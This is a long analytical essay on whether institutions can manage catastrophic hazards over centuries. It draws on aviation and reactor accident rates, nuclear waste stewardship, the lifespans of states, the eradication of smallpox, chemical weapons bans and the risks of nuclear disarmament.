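One fatal accident in 5.6 million flights is an extremely low risk per flight, which is the figure that matters to a passenger. But if a fatal crash anywhere would end the world, it would last about 53 days on average at that rate and with 2025's traffic. For a catastrophe that could start in any one place and reach everyone, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one failure anywhere in a year.

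By that measure, even well-run industries look unsafe. Airlines have fatal accidents every year. Commercial reactors suffered core damage in six of the 57 years from 1956, when Britain opened the Calder Hall power station, to 2012. At least one known laboratory escape happened in 11 of the 22 years from 2000 to 2021.

Aviation's progress also depended on crashes, whereas an existential catastrophe can't be allowed to happen even once. To have a 90 per cent chance of going 10,000 years without a fatal accident at 2025's level of traffic, airlines would need a fatal accident rate of no more than one per 3.7 trillion flights, about 650,000 times lower than today's. If the rate kept halving every decade, they would reach that level in roughly 190 years, after about a hundred more fatal accidents.

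Aviation's level of safety is a poor guide to a danger such as nuclear war, but its rate of improvement is more useful. Airlines had frequent accidents, open investigations, strong regulators and customers whose lives were at stake, and they cut the risk by about 7 per cent a year. Garwin's calculation for nuclear war required a cut of 20 per cent a year, for ever. Governments have few failures to learn from, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to reduce the risk nearly three times as fast as airlines did.

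The long-run chance of nuclear war depends heavily on which field's rate of improvement it follows. If the chance is 1 per cent this year and falls at aviation's pace, the chance that a war ever happens is about 13 per cent. Reactors in the United States are a slower example. The NRC estimates that the yearly chance of core damage somewhere in the country halved between the mid-1990s and 2016, from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, though part of that drop came from better models rather than safer plants. If the yearly chance of war fell at that pace, the chance of an eventual war would be about 25 per cent. If it never fell, war would eventually be certain. The laboratory data are too poor to rule out a similar lack of improvement in laboratory safety.

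Reactors also show that risk estimates made before there is a record to check them against can be too low. Rasmussen's study was careful, but the worldwide accident rate was about ten times higher than it predicted, partly because some reactor designs and types of disaster were outside its scope. Any assessment of a new danger also has a limited scope, so it would be sensible to assume that a calculated risk could be ten times too low, or worse if the calculation assumes that many safeguards fail independently.

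Most of these figures leave out deliberate harm. Airbus excludes sabotage, terrorism and military action from its accident counts, and the NRC's estimates exclude attacks on reactors. Engineers can reasonably leave these out when they want to know whether their machines work. But in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's model of nuclear war, accident records are relevant mainly to mistaken launches and give almost no help in estimating how often a leader will choose to attack.

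## Whether institutions can last as long as the danger

The accident rates for reactors, laboratories and airliners all come from years when there were trained, paid staff and a regulator who could shut down operations. Managing a hazard that lasts for centuries requires people, money, knowledge and authority in every generation. If any of these runs out, past accident rates are a poor guide to future ones.

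### Weinberg's bargain

Alvin Weinberg, who calculated how often 10,000 reactors would melt down, also asked who would look after them. In a 1971 lecture, published in 1972 as "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", he said that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy, and in return society had to provide "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to (quoted in the blog Nuclear Green, 2010).

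An organisation can easily have either vigilance (somebody competent is watching today) or longevity (somebody will still be there in five hundred years) without the other.

In his 1978 report, Weinberg explained why reactor safety is a permanent problem. A large reactor contains about 15 billion curies of radioactivity (one curie is roughly the activity of a gram of radium), and the same will be true of reactors in 500 years. He wrote that a reactor is not something one walks away from, so the industry would need a kind of institutional immortality. His model was the Dutch dike system, which dedicated professionals had maintained for about 1,000 years.

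Weinberg knew that nobody could guarantee this. He recalled that Hitler's Reich was supposed to last 1,000 years but collapsed after about a decade. But he was encouraged by the survival of Europe's cathedrals and universities and Asia's Buddhist temples, and noticed that each belonged to a particular, almost sacred place. He proposed putting all American reactors and fuel plants on about 100 large sites and dedicating the land permanently, as countries do with national parks. With eight reactors each, the sites could supply about 1,000 gigawatts. They would also have stronger staffs and better security than many small sites.

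Weinberg partly assumes what he needs to prove, which is that someone who understands radioactivity will always be around. On that basis, he wrote that waste and worn-out reactors would stop being problems once people accepted that the nuclear system was permanent. Closing an old reactor would then mean little more than locking the door. But Germany shut its last power reactors in April 2023 and still has to look after their waste. Large sites also make it easier for one event to wreck several reactors, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

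The blog Nuclear Green objects that engineers could have avoided the bargain from the start. Weinberg's own laboratory had developed molten-salt reactors, which use fluoride salts that don't burn and could destroy plutonium and other long-lived waste. If the blog is right, better design could greatly shorten how long anyone has to watch over the waste. Even then, some of what remains would stay hazardous for longer than most plans cover. Applegate and Dycus (1998), in *Institutional Controls or Emperor's Clothes*, use the rule of thumb that a radioactive material stays hazardous for about ten half-lives. For strontium-90, that is nearly 300 years, which is longer than the United States has existed.

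### What the Dutch dikes show

Some institutions have managed a danger for centuries. Local Dutch water boards, which raise their own taxes to maintain dikes and drains, go back to the thirteenth century. They have outlasted Habsburg rule, the Dutch Republic and Napoleon's occupation.

Their record of vigilance is less impressive. In 1421 the St Elizabeth's flood submerged a large area of farmland near Dordrecht, much of which was never farmed again. On the night of 31 January 1953 a storm broke through the dikes in the south-west and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. Government engineers had warned since the 1930s that many of the dikes were too low.

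The country survived both floods and learned from them. After 1953 it closed off several sea inlets and set a much stricter standard for its most crowded region, where the defences had to withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. Even so, the sea has about a 10 per cent chance of rising above that level at least once in 1,000 years.

The people who maintain dikes also have unusually strong reasons to do the job. Those who pay for a dike live behind it, can see the water, and would be among the first to drown if it failed. Buried waste is out of sight and may harm strangers centuries later. The Dutch case shows that an institution can last for a thousand years when its failures are visible and survivable, but it offers little reassurance about a hazard that must not escape even once.

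### Institutional constancy

In a 1996 article, the political scientists Todd La Porte and Ann Keller named Weinberg's requirement "institutional constancy". It means that an organisation stays committed to its mission, and to the daily work the mission requires, while politics and society change. This is a harder test than high-reliability researchers usually apply. An aircraft carrier's crew, for example, has to land planes safely only until the navy scraps the ship, perhaps fifty years after its launch.

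La Porte and Keller argued that constancy takes both political will and practical capacity. Signs of will include a written commitment, leaders who keep repeating it, a culture that passes it on to new staff, and outside regulators and watchdogs who would notice backsliding. Capacity means having the money and skills to do the work, passing knowledge to the next generation of workers, and detecting and repairing failures early. A government might sincerely promise to guard a waste dump forever but lack staff who can interpret the monitoring data.

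People demand more constancy when a technology could do great and irreversible harm, when its benefits come long before its burdens, and when they distrust the organisation in charge. Nuclear waste meets all three conditions. The people who used the electricity or felt safer because of the bombs have already benefited, but their descendants will inherit the waste.

*Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges* (La Porte, 1998) applied the idea to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. La Porte spent about a year on and off at its plutonium facility and interviewed more than 110 people. The laboratory had a research culture but was about to start factory work, making up to 50 plutonium warhead cores a year. Bruce Matthews, who ran the plutonium division, wrote in the preface that the mission to manage plutonium "will outlive us all". He worried most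 about public trust. His plan for the mission relied on formal mentoring, strong plutonium science, safe operations, a record of delivering on time and the involvement of local people.

These are sensible things to want, but it is hard to know whether they are enough. La Porte himself wrote that there was very little analysis to guide the design of such institutions. No organisation has managed plutonium for even a century, so nobody can compare organisations with and without constancy over that long.

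### America's nuclear waste sites

The largest practical test so far is the land the United States contaminated while making nuclear weapons. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) examined the government's plans for 144 sites. More than 100 would need long-term stewardship after the clean-up, and the government thought it would probably never be able to release 109 of them in full for unrestricted use. It had spent about $50 billion on the work and expected to spend another $151 billion to $195 billion.

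The plans relied heavily on *institutional controls*, such as fences, guards, warning signs and legal limits on land use. The National Research Council's committee gave one of its findings the heading "Institutional Controls Will Fail". It expected failures, possibly soon, and judged that stewardship might replace clean-up for tens to a few hundred years, but might not be acceptable at all for hazards lasting thousands of years.

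The committee also noticed that engineers and administrators faced different standards. Anyone assessing a deep repository for the most radioactive waste had to consider every event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million a year. No similar test existed for the organisation responsible for keeping people off a contaminated field. Leaving the waste in place and guarding it could therefore look safer than digging it up, because nobody had calculated the chance that the organisation would stop guarding it.

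American law did little to close this gap. Applegate and Dycus found that the clean-up statutes neither set effective limits on the future use of contaminated land nor created institutions to enforce them. Regulators weighed long-term effectiveness against other considerations, including cost.

At West Valley, a site in New York State, the government's draft planned for far less time than the waste will stay dangerous. A company reprocessed nuclear fuel there for six years and left waste that includes plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. *The Real Costs of Cleaning Up Nuclear Waste* (Napoleon, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) compared two government options. One was to dig up all the waste over about 73 years and release the land. The other was to leave much of it buried and maintain the site for tens of thousands of years. The draft budgeted for only about 200 years of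 maintenance, less than 1 per cent of plutonium-239's half-life.

Over the longer period, burial looked much worse. The plateau is eroding, and Napoleon and colleagues predicted damaging gullies within a few hundred years. They also estimated the cost if controls failed catastrophically in year 500 and Erie County had to replace its drinking water. According to SEHN's press release *First-Ever Study by Economists & Scientists Reveals True Costs of Nuclear Waste*, leaving the waste on site could cost more than $27 billion, and digging it up would be cheaper.

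That conclusion depends on how much weight distant costs receive. Economists normally *discount* future costs, because a dollar invested today will be worth more later. NIRS's *Valuing the Future*, a summary of the study's chapter on institutional controls, notes that at a modest 1.4 per cent a year, $1 million of damage in 1,000 years counts as about $1 today. The study therefore argued for a rate at or near zero. A rate that low is a reasonable ethical choice, but it strongly favours digging.

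The study should be read with some caution. The state legislature paid for it, and several of its reviewers worked for campaign groups that wanted the waste removed. The failure in year 500 is an assumption, and excavated waste still has to go somewhere. But the study was right that the shorter plan left out most of the problem. GAO's *Nuclear Waste*, a later report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the full cost and scope of the West Valley clean-up were still unknown.

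### How long states and organisations last

NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, writes that Iceland is the only present-day government or nation with an unbroken lineage going back 1,000 years. It doesn't explain how it determined this, and the answer depends on what counts as a break. Iceland came under the Norwegian crown in 1262, and its parliament, the Althing, did not exist from 1800 until the 1840s. If Iceland still qualifies, Denmark's monarchy and Japan's imperial line have a good claim too.

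Survival analysis is more informative. Researchers list many states with their start and end dates, then calculate the hazard rate at each age, which is the share of states lasting to that age that ended at it. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman did this for 41 ancient empires and found a roughly constant rate, meaning that an old empire was about as likely to fall in a given year as a young one. The average lifetime was about 220 years.

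A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), reached a gloomier result. Across hundreds of premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality or increasingly complex administration might explain the rise, but it's impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

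Companies last a much shorter time. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms from 1950 to 2009 and found that about half disappeared every ten years, whatever their age. Many had merged with or been bought by another firm, so their work may have continued, but the new owner might not have cared about the old firm's promises.

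The table applies these constant rates to a body that has to guard something. The last row gives the rate that body would need for a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

| Guardian | Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded company | About 1 in 15 | 0.1% | Effectively zero |
| Ancient empire | About 1 in 220 | 63% | 1% |
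| A guardian good enough for 1,000 years | About 1 in 9,500 | 99% | 90% |

An empire would have to be about 43 times more durable than average to meet the target in the last row. In a given year, the collapse of an average empire is about 450,000 times more likely than the rarest event a repository engineer has to consider.

Modern states may last longer, because conquest has become much rarer since 1945 and most governments can now keep records and collect taxes in ways ancient rulers couldn't. But no modern state has existed in its present form long enough to test a claim about 1,000 years. The ageing result also weakens the reassurance Ord found in long survival. In premodern states, any link between long survival and lower risk seems to have been too weak to offset the rise in risk as they aged.

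A task can also survive the fall of the state responsible for it. Dutch water boards kept working under one ruler after another. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in four new countries. By the end of 1996 Russia had taken back the warheads from the other three, as far as outsiders know without losing control of any. But a task can lapse even while the state is stable. This takes only a missed budget or a new minister, so it is probably the more common danger.

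### How control decays

The National Research Council describes an "atrophy of vigilance", in which success makes people careless. Before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, more than 8,000 tankers had sailed in and out of the Alaskan port of Valdez over more than a decade without a catastrophe. When it ran aground, a third mate was in charge of the ship, and the Coast Guard staff on duty weren't bothering to watch their radar, which had been replaced earlier with a weaker set to cut costs.

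The good record was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. By the rule of three, 8,000 safe voyages show only that the chance of disaster on each one was probably below about 1 in 2,700. If people respond to a long period without disasters by cutting back the precautions that prevented them, they increase the danger while believing it has fallen.

Funding tends to shrink through small cuts. The National Research Council observes that organisations under pressure protect what they see as their core work, and that monitoring looks unproductive when it never finds anything. If a budget falls by 2 per cent a year, no single cut is likely to alarm anyone, but only 36 per cent of the budget is left after fifty years.

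Promises to pay are also easy to undo, because one US Congress can't bind later ones. Congress passed a carefully negotiated law on nuclear waste in 1982, and within ten years it had made two major changes to it with little debate. One dropped the search for a second repository and made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the preferred site for the first. The other ended Nevada's guaranteed funding for its own scientific research on the site. In 2010 the Obama administration abandoned the Yucca Mountain project. The country still has no permanent repository for its spent reactor fuel.

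Responsibility can also be split between organisations. In the late 1990s Congress moved one group of contaminated sites from the Department of Energy to the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps would clean up each site and hand it back two years later. The department therefore had little say over how thorough the clean-up was, although it would have to look after any contamination that remained.

Skills disappear when nobody uses them. In the 2000s the United States found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material in one of its main submarine warheads. Congressional auditors reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the original process and almost all the experts had retired or left. This happened within about twenty years, in a rich and stable country that badly wanted the material. Knowledge of where waste lies is even easier to lose. The National Research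 Council found that early operators at some sites had left no proper record of what they had buried or where.

Warnings become harder to understand as language changes. NIRS notes that *Beowulf* is about 1,000 years old and that only a few specialists can read it in the original English. A warning sign written today might be just as hard to read in 1,000 years unless somebody keeps translating it.

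Regulators can also give way to the people they regulate, which political scientists call *capture*. At contaminated sites, the pressure often comes from developers and from local politicians who want jobs. Rocky Flats, a former plutonium plant near Denver, was once remote, but the region's population grew fivefold between 1930 and 1999, and by then suburbs were spreading towards the fence. The National Research Council warned that developers may keep pushing long after most residents have lost interest and the records have disappeared.

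Sometimes control fails without a war or revolution, because people leave. A radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved out of its building in 1985 and left behind a machine containing caesium-137. Two years later scavengers took the machine apart and sold the pieces. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated.

War makes dangerous technologies harder to manage. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine in March 2022. Since then, the plant has lost all outside power at least ten times, and staff have had to run diesel generators to cool fuel in reactors that had already shut down.

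### Planning for failure

The National Research Council concluded that planners should assume their controls will fail and should limit the harm when they do. Other things being equal, planners should remove contamination where they can, isolate what they cannot remove, and use stewardship with a high risk of failure only as a last resort. The council preferred methods that would let later generations clean a site again. It also suggested turning some sites into nature reserves, where land use changes slowly, or nuclear history parks, where visitors would preserve the memory of the danger.

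Another suggestion is a trust fund, which would make it harder for a future government to save money by ending the monitoring. Citizens could earn rewards for catching lapses, although the committee warned that they lose interest too. It also recommended giving several organisations overlapping duties, so that one could catch what another missed. But the same study describes how people in large organisations assume that a shared problem is somebody else's job, so overlap could backfire. It helps only if each body knows exactly what it has to check.

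The committee found that some arrangements had worked fairly well over periods of up to 100 years. They tended to have steady funding, public oversight and incentives that suited the task. This finding is useful for a hazard that will fade or become easier to remove within a century, but it doesn't show that the same arrangements could work for a thousand years.

### Staying safe when abandoned

The alternative is to make the hazard need less looking after. *Active safety* requires people or machines to keep doing something to prevent harm, while *passive safety* prevents harm even if they all stop. In the abandoned clinic, a source that nobody could remove without heavy equipment would have been safer than one behind an unlocked door.

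Reactors are a clear case of active safety because nobody can switch off their radioactivity. In his 1979 article *Nuclear Energy*, Weinberg explained that a large reactor's radioactivity produces about 200,000 kilowatts of heat while it runs and still 8,500 kilowatts one week after shutdown. If nobody cools the fuel, it can melt. Newer designs give operators more time. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to cool itself for 72 hours without outside power or human action. That would help in a blackout, but not if the staff had left permanently.

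Deep burial is the best-known attempt at lasting passive safety. Finland has dug a repository called Onkalo more than 400 metres into bedrock, where copper canisters and clay are meant to contain spent fuel. Once workers have sealed the tunnels, nobody should have to guard it. Applegate and Dycus wrote that most of America's weapons waste would instead stay at or near the surface, with the rest going to two planned deep repositories. The waste left near the surface would need much more effort to keep isolated.

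Weinberg thought nuclear waste was manageable. At Oklo in Gabon, underground uranium deposits once ran as natural reactors for about 500,000 years. Many of their waste products, and essentially all of their plutonium, have stayed in place for almost 2 billion years with nobody looking after them. He added that cave paintings had survived for 12,000 years, and that after about 1,000 years high-level waste would be no more hazardous than the uranium it came from.

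These examples show that rock can hold waste for a very long time. They don't show how often it does, because we can only study cases where the evidence survived, such as Oklo and the caves that still have their paintings. The figure of 1,000 years also depends on comparing waste with natural uranium. Under Applegate and Dycus's measure of ten half-lives, plutonium-239 would be hazardous for about 240,000 years. Choosing a good site and testing it still matter a great deal.

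A passive system also needs active care until somebody closes it. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores weapons waste in a salt bed about 650 metres underground. In February 2014 a drum burst there and released radioactivity because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The repository stopped taking waste for about three years. The drum came from Los Alamos, where La Porte had studied institutional constancy in the 1990s.

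Some people object to sealing waste away. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, whose argument NIRS summarises, would keep it above ground and monitor it, so that later generations can make their own decisions and use better technology. This respects their freedom if they are richer and more capable than we are, but leaves them with a hazard they can't manage if they are poor, at war or unaware of the waste. Burial is safer if the waste is neglected, while surface storage makes mistakes easier to correct. Control often lapses within decades, so neglect seems the greater worry for waste that lasts for millennia.

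Nuclear weapons fit this scheme less well. A warhead in a locked bunker does not launch itself, and many modern warheads lose much of their power unless technicians regularly replace their tritium, a form of hydrogen with a half-life of about twelve years. Neglect would therefore slowly disable much of an arsenal, though thieves could still take the plutonium. The greater danger is that the people looking after the weapons might use them. Governments can't remove that danger by making the weapons fully passive because, as Nye argued, weapons that could never be used would not deter anyone. A government therefore has to trust the people who control its weapons for as long as it depends on them for deterrence.

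## What elimination achieves and what it leaves behind

A school that removes its asbestos can cancel the inspections, because nobody has a reason to put it back. But somebody has to keep checking after the last weapon is gone, because people who know how to make weapons can make them again. Governments have tried to eliminate smallpox, chemical weapons, biological weapons and gases that destroy the ozone layer, with widely varying results.

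### Smallpox after eradication

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Vaccination teams eliminated it country by country until October 1977, when a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person to catch it naturally. The World Health Organization (WHO) sent commissions to look for hidden cases and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Because the virus infects only humans, it could not survive in animals, and the yearly risk of a natural outbreak fell practically to zero.

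Laboratories still had the smallpox virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox she had caught in a building where researchers were studying it. Governments later gathered the known samples at two sites, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian laboratory near Novosibirsk. Grant writes in *WHO punts on smallpox* that WHO first planned to destroy both stocks in 1993. According to WHO, its member states decided in 1996 to destroy them in June 1999 instead, but they have kept postponing it. The campaign group PHM has repeatedly called on them to destroy the stocks. The argument for waiting is that scientists use the live virus to develop vaccines, tests and drugs in case smallpox returns naturally, by accident or through an attack.

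So a small part of the danger is still being managed. WHO inspectors are supposed to visit each laboratory every two years. WHO (2026) reports that inspectors in Atlanta in spring 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction. But WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list no inspection of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the Covid-19 pandemic. The two official stocks may not be the only ones. In 2014, staff clearing out a cold room near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which held live virus.

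Destroying every vial of smallpox would no longer be enough. In 2016 Canadian researchers told a WHO committee that they had made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from scratch. The virologist David Evans and his team worked from a published genome and used DNA that a manufacturer had made chemically. Berger (2018), in *Policy case study synthesis of horsepox virus*, puts the cost at $100,000 and the time at six months. The team wanted to develop a better smallpox vaccine, and the University of Alberta's *Creation of synthetic horsepox virus could lead to more effective smallpox vaccine* (2018) reports that the virus protected mice against a related disease.

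The German virologist Gerd Sutter told *Science*, "If it's possible with horsepox, it's possible with smallpox." Koblentz writes in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone reacted when the company that funded Evans's work announced it had made a second relative of smallpox.

Experts disagree about how much the synthesis of horsepox matters. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) calls it a step towards the return of smallpox as a threat. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, thought such work would remain too technically difficult for some would-be attackers to copy, even after Evans published his methods. Both can be right, because a method too difficult for an amateur may be routine for a well-equipped state laboratory. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that American rules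 on dangerous research did not cover the project, which was privately funded and took place abroad. Two biosecurity researchers writing in Nautilus accept that nobody can close every route to misuse, and want rules that make secret work harder to do and easier to detect.

Smallpox eradication also led countries to stop routine vaccination, so most people under about 45 have no protection. Outbreaks are now far less likely, but one that escaped early control could spread faster than it would have in 1970. The benefit of eradication still far outweighs this vulnerability, because smallpox was killing around two million people a year when the final campaign began in 1967.

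### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and international inspectors verified their destruction. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The United States destroyed the world's last declared munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky in July 2023.

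Chemical attacks continued throughout this period. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 sarin killed more than eighty people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the government responsible. That year assassins also used the nerve agent VX to kill the half-brother of North Korea's leader in a Malaysian airport. In 2018 Russian agents used another nerve agent, Novichok, in the English city of Salisbury, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile.

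Inspectors could count only what governments showed them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but no member did so in the treaty's first twenty-five years. Some weapons also can't be eliminated. Syrian forces, for example, dropped chlorine, which every country needs to treat water.

The treaty still achieved a good deal. An army that wants to gas a whole front needs large factories, filled shells and trained troops, all of which are hard to hide. Destroying the stockpiles made that kind of war much less likely, though assassinations and attacks on single towns remained possible. For someone worried mainly about the largest catastrophes, the lower risk of large-scale chemical war is most of the benefit.

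The ban on biological weapons did not stop a very large Soviet programme. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any inspectors. At about the same time, the Soviet Union, one of the convention's main sponsors, set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. It included the VECTOR institute, which now holds one of the two official smallpox stocks.

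Western governments had suspicions about the Soviet biological weapons programme, especially after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned its scale only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992. The United States had destroyed its own biological weapons by 1973. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old weapons sites in 1991. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and removed one of the excuses for it.

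### Gases that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has worked much better. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Countries have stopped making and using about 99 per cent of them, and scientists expect the ozone hole over Antarctica to close in the 2060s. Old refrigerators and insulation still contain CFCs and will leak them for decades.

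Factories everywhere should have stopped making one of these gases, CFC-11, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues used American government measurements of the atmosphere to show that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Other scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 per cent of the increase to eastern China, where campaigners had found foam makers using the gas illegally. The Chinese authorities closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions were back to their earlier level.

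The scientists could detect this because CFC-11 lasts about fifty years and spreads around the planet, so releasing thousands of tonnes of it anywhere changes the air over Hawaii. Even so, six years passed between the start of the increase and the first published evidence. The ozone layer can recover from a delay that long, but a country might already have lost to a rival that had spent six years secretly building bombs.

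### What makes a ban easier to keep

In all of these cases, people destroyed objects but kept the knowledge of how to make them. After elimination, they no longer had to guard a stock, but they had to detect its return and respond in time. That job has no end date either, and the inspectors can lose funding, skill or interest just as the guards of a waste dump can. Which job is easier depends on the technology.

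| | Substitutes | How visible production is | Time to rebuild | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying gases | For nearly every use | Very, because the gas is in the air everywhere | Probably months | Some profit |
| Chemical weapons | Ordinary explosives, for most military purposes | Large plants are visible, small batches are not | Probably months for an arsenal | Terror, but rarely victory |
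| Smallpox and other biological weapons | Other weapons | Hardly at all, in an ordinary laboratory | Months or years for a skilled team | Possibly a lot, but the disease could spread to its own people |
| Nuclear weapons | None that deters as strongly | New bomb material is fairly visible, hidden stocks are not | Weeks to years | Possibly the power to dictate terms |

The entries are rough judgements, but they explain much of the difference in results. A good substitute removes most of the reason to cheat. A writer in Common Dreams argues more generally that people drop a useless device without having to forget how it works. Visible production gives other countries time to object. Proposals to prohibit superintelligence would have to pass the same tests.

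Nuclear weapons do badly in the last column because a single violation could have much larger consequences than it does with CFCs. A foam maker that uses illegal CFCs saves a little money, and other foam makers lose a few sales. A government with ten secret bombs might be able to threaten everyone if nobody else had any.

### Forgetting how to build a bomb

American leaders have seriously considered abolishing nuclear weapons only twice, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank. They did so in 1946, before any other country had the bomb, and again after the Cold War, when President Obama endorsed the goal in Prague in 2009. A common objection to abolition is that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

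In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this was only partly true. Textbook physics will survive, but bomb-making also depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, like riding a bicycle. If the last designers die without training successors, a country would have to work much of it out again.

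Their evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first bombs. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, yet it took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Much of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, but the engineers also had to develop the skills for themselves. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though its scientists had worked on the American project. Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and estimated, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that only a few dozen fully experienced ones were left.

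They conceded that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Lost skill therefore slows the return of a modern arsenal more than it slows the first weapon, which would be a disarmed world's main worry.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a range of ways to disarm, from dismantling warheads but keeping the parts to giving up every means of making more. Restricting civilian reactors as well would make disarmament even harder to reverse, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees its members the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Ritchie accepts that a determined state could probably rebuild its weapons eventually, whatever it had destroyed, so "adequate" irreversibility is the most anyone can hope for.

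South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons of its own and then given them up. By 1989 it had six bombs and parts for a seventh. President de Klerk ordered their destruction, and technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed most of the design documents. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal until March 1993 that the bombs had existed. International inspectors had to check the work afterwards, by interviewing staff and comparing years of uranium production records with the uranium that was left. They found no sign that any material was missing.

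South Africa kept the uranium, reportedly about 200 kilograms, enough for several bombs. In 2007 armed intruders broke into the site that houses it but did not reach the uranium. The country has shown no sign of rebuilding its weapons in more than thirty years. But it had little to gain by cheating, because it had no nuclear-armed enemy nearby, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the white government was about to lose power to people it had long treated as enemies. Russia and the United States, by contrast, would be giving up thousands of weapons while each worried about the other.

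### Racing to rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop the theory of deterrence, complained that supporters of abolition had never explained why a world without nuclear weapons would be safer. Schelling (2009) pointed out in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that no country had these weapons in 1939, but one invented, built and used them before the war ended. A modern government could build them much faster. It could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a freezer or at the bottom of a well, and he thought a responsible government would do so because it would have to assume that others had.

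Schelling wrote that after elimination, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." If a major war seemed likely, every former nuclear power would rush to rebuild. He thought the first to succeed might bomb its rivals' nuclear sites while demanding their surrender, or threaten to do so unless they let inspectors in to dismantle everything. Knowing this in advance, each government would keep teams on alert and targets ready.

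The writer Jonathan Schell drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In *The Abolition* (1984), he argued that the ability to rebuild would itself deter cheating, because any country that rearmed would soon face rivals who had done the same: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan of 1946. The plan would have placed international nuclear plants in several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs.

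Elimination mainly gains time. McFarlane (1984) explains in a review of *The Abolition* that a world with ready missiles is moments away from destruction, and that dismantling them would move it months or even years away. After that, a false alarm might lead a country to start producing weapons, but it could not launch any that night.

How quickly a country could rearm depends largely on what its government decides to keep. One of Schell's readers, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, wrote of the hope that countries could rearm in about a month. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of everything. Schelling thought India might need only a few weeks if it kept its staff and supplies ready.

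Suppose two rivals have eliminated their weapons and each needs R months to build new ones. If one starts secretly and the other notices D months later and starts at once, the cheat is armed after R months and its rival after D + R. The cheat therefore has a monopoly for D months, however long rebuilding takes. If the cheat instead kept some finished bombs hidden, and its rival starts building only when they are revealed, the monopoly lasts R months from then.

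If rebuilding takes two years and inspectors notice a secret factory after six months, the rival has eighteen months to negotiate or attack the factory before the first bomb exists. But a hidden stock of bombs would give its owner a two-year monopoly. Cutting the rebuilding time, R, to one month shortens that monopoly to a month, but leaves almost no time for inspectors to catch a secret factory or for diplomats to stop a race. Schell's proposal depends on quick rebuilding, which is also what makes the race Schelling describes most dangerous, so no single value of R solves both problems.

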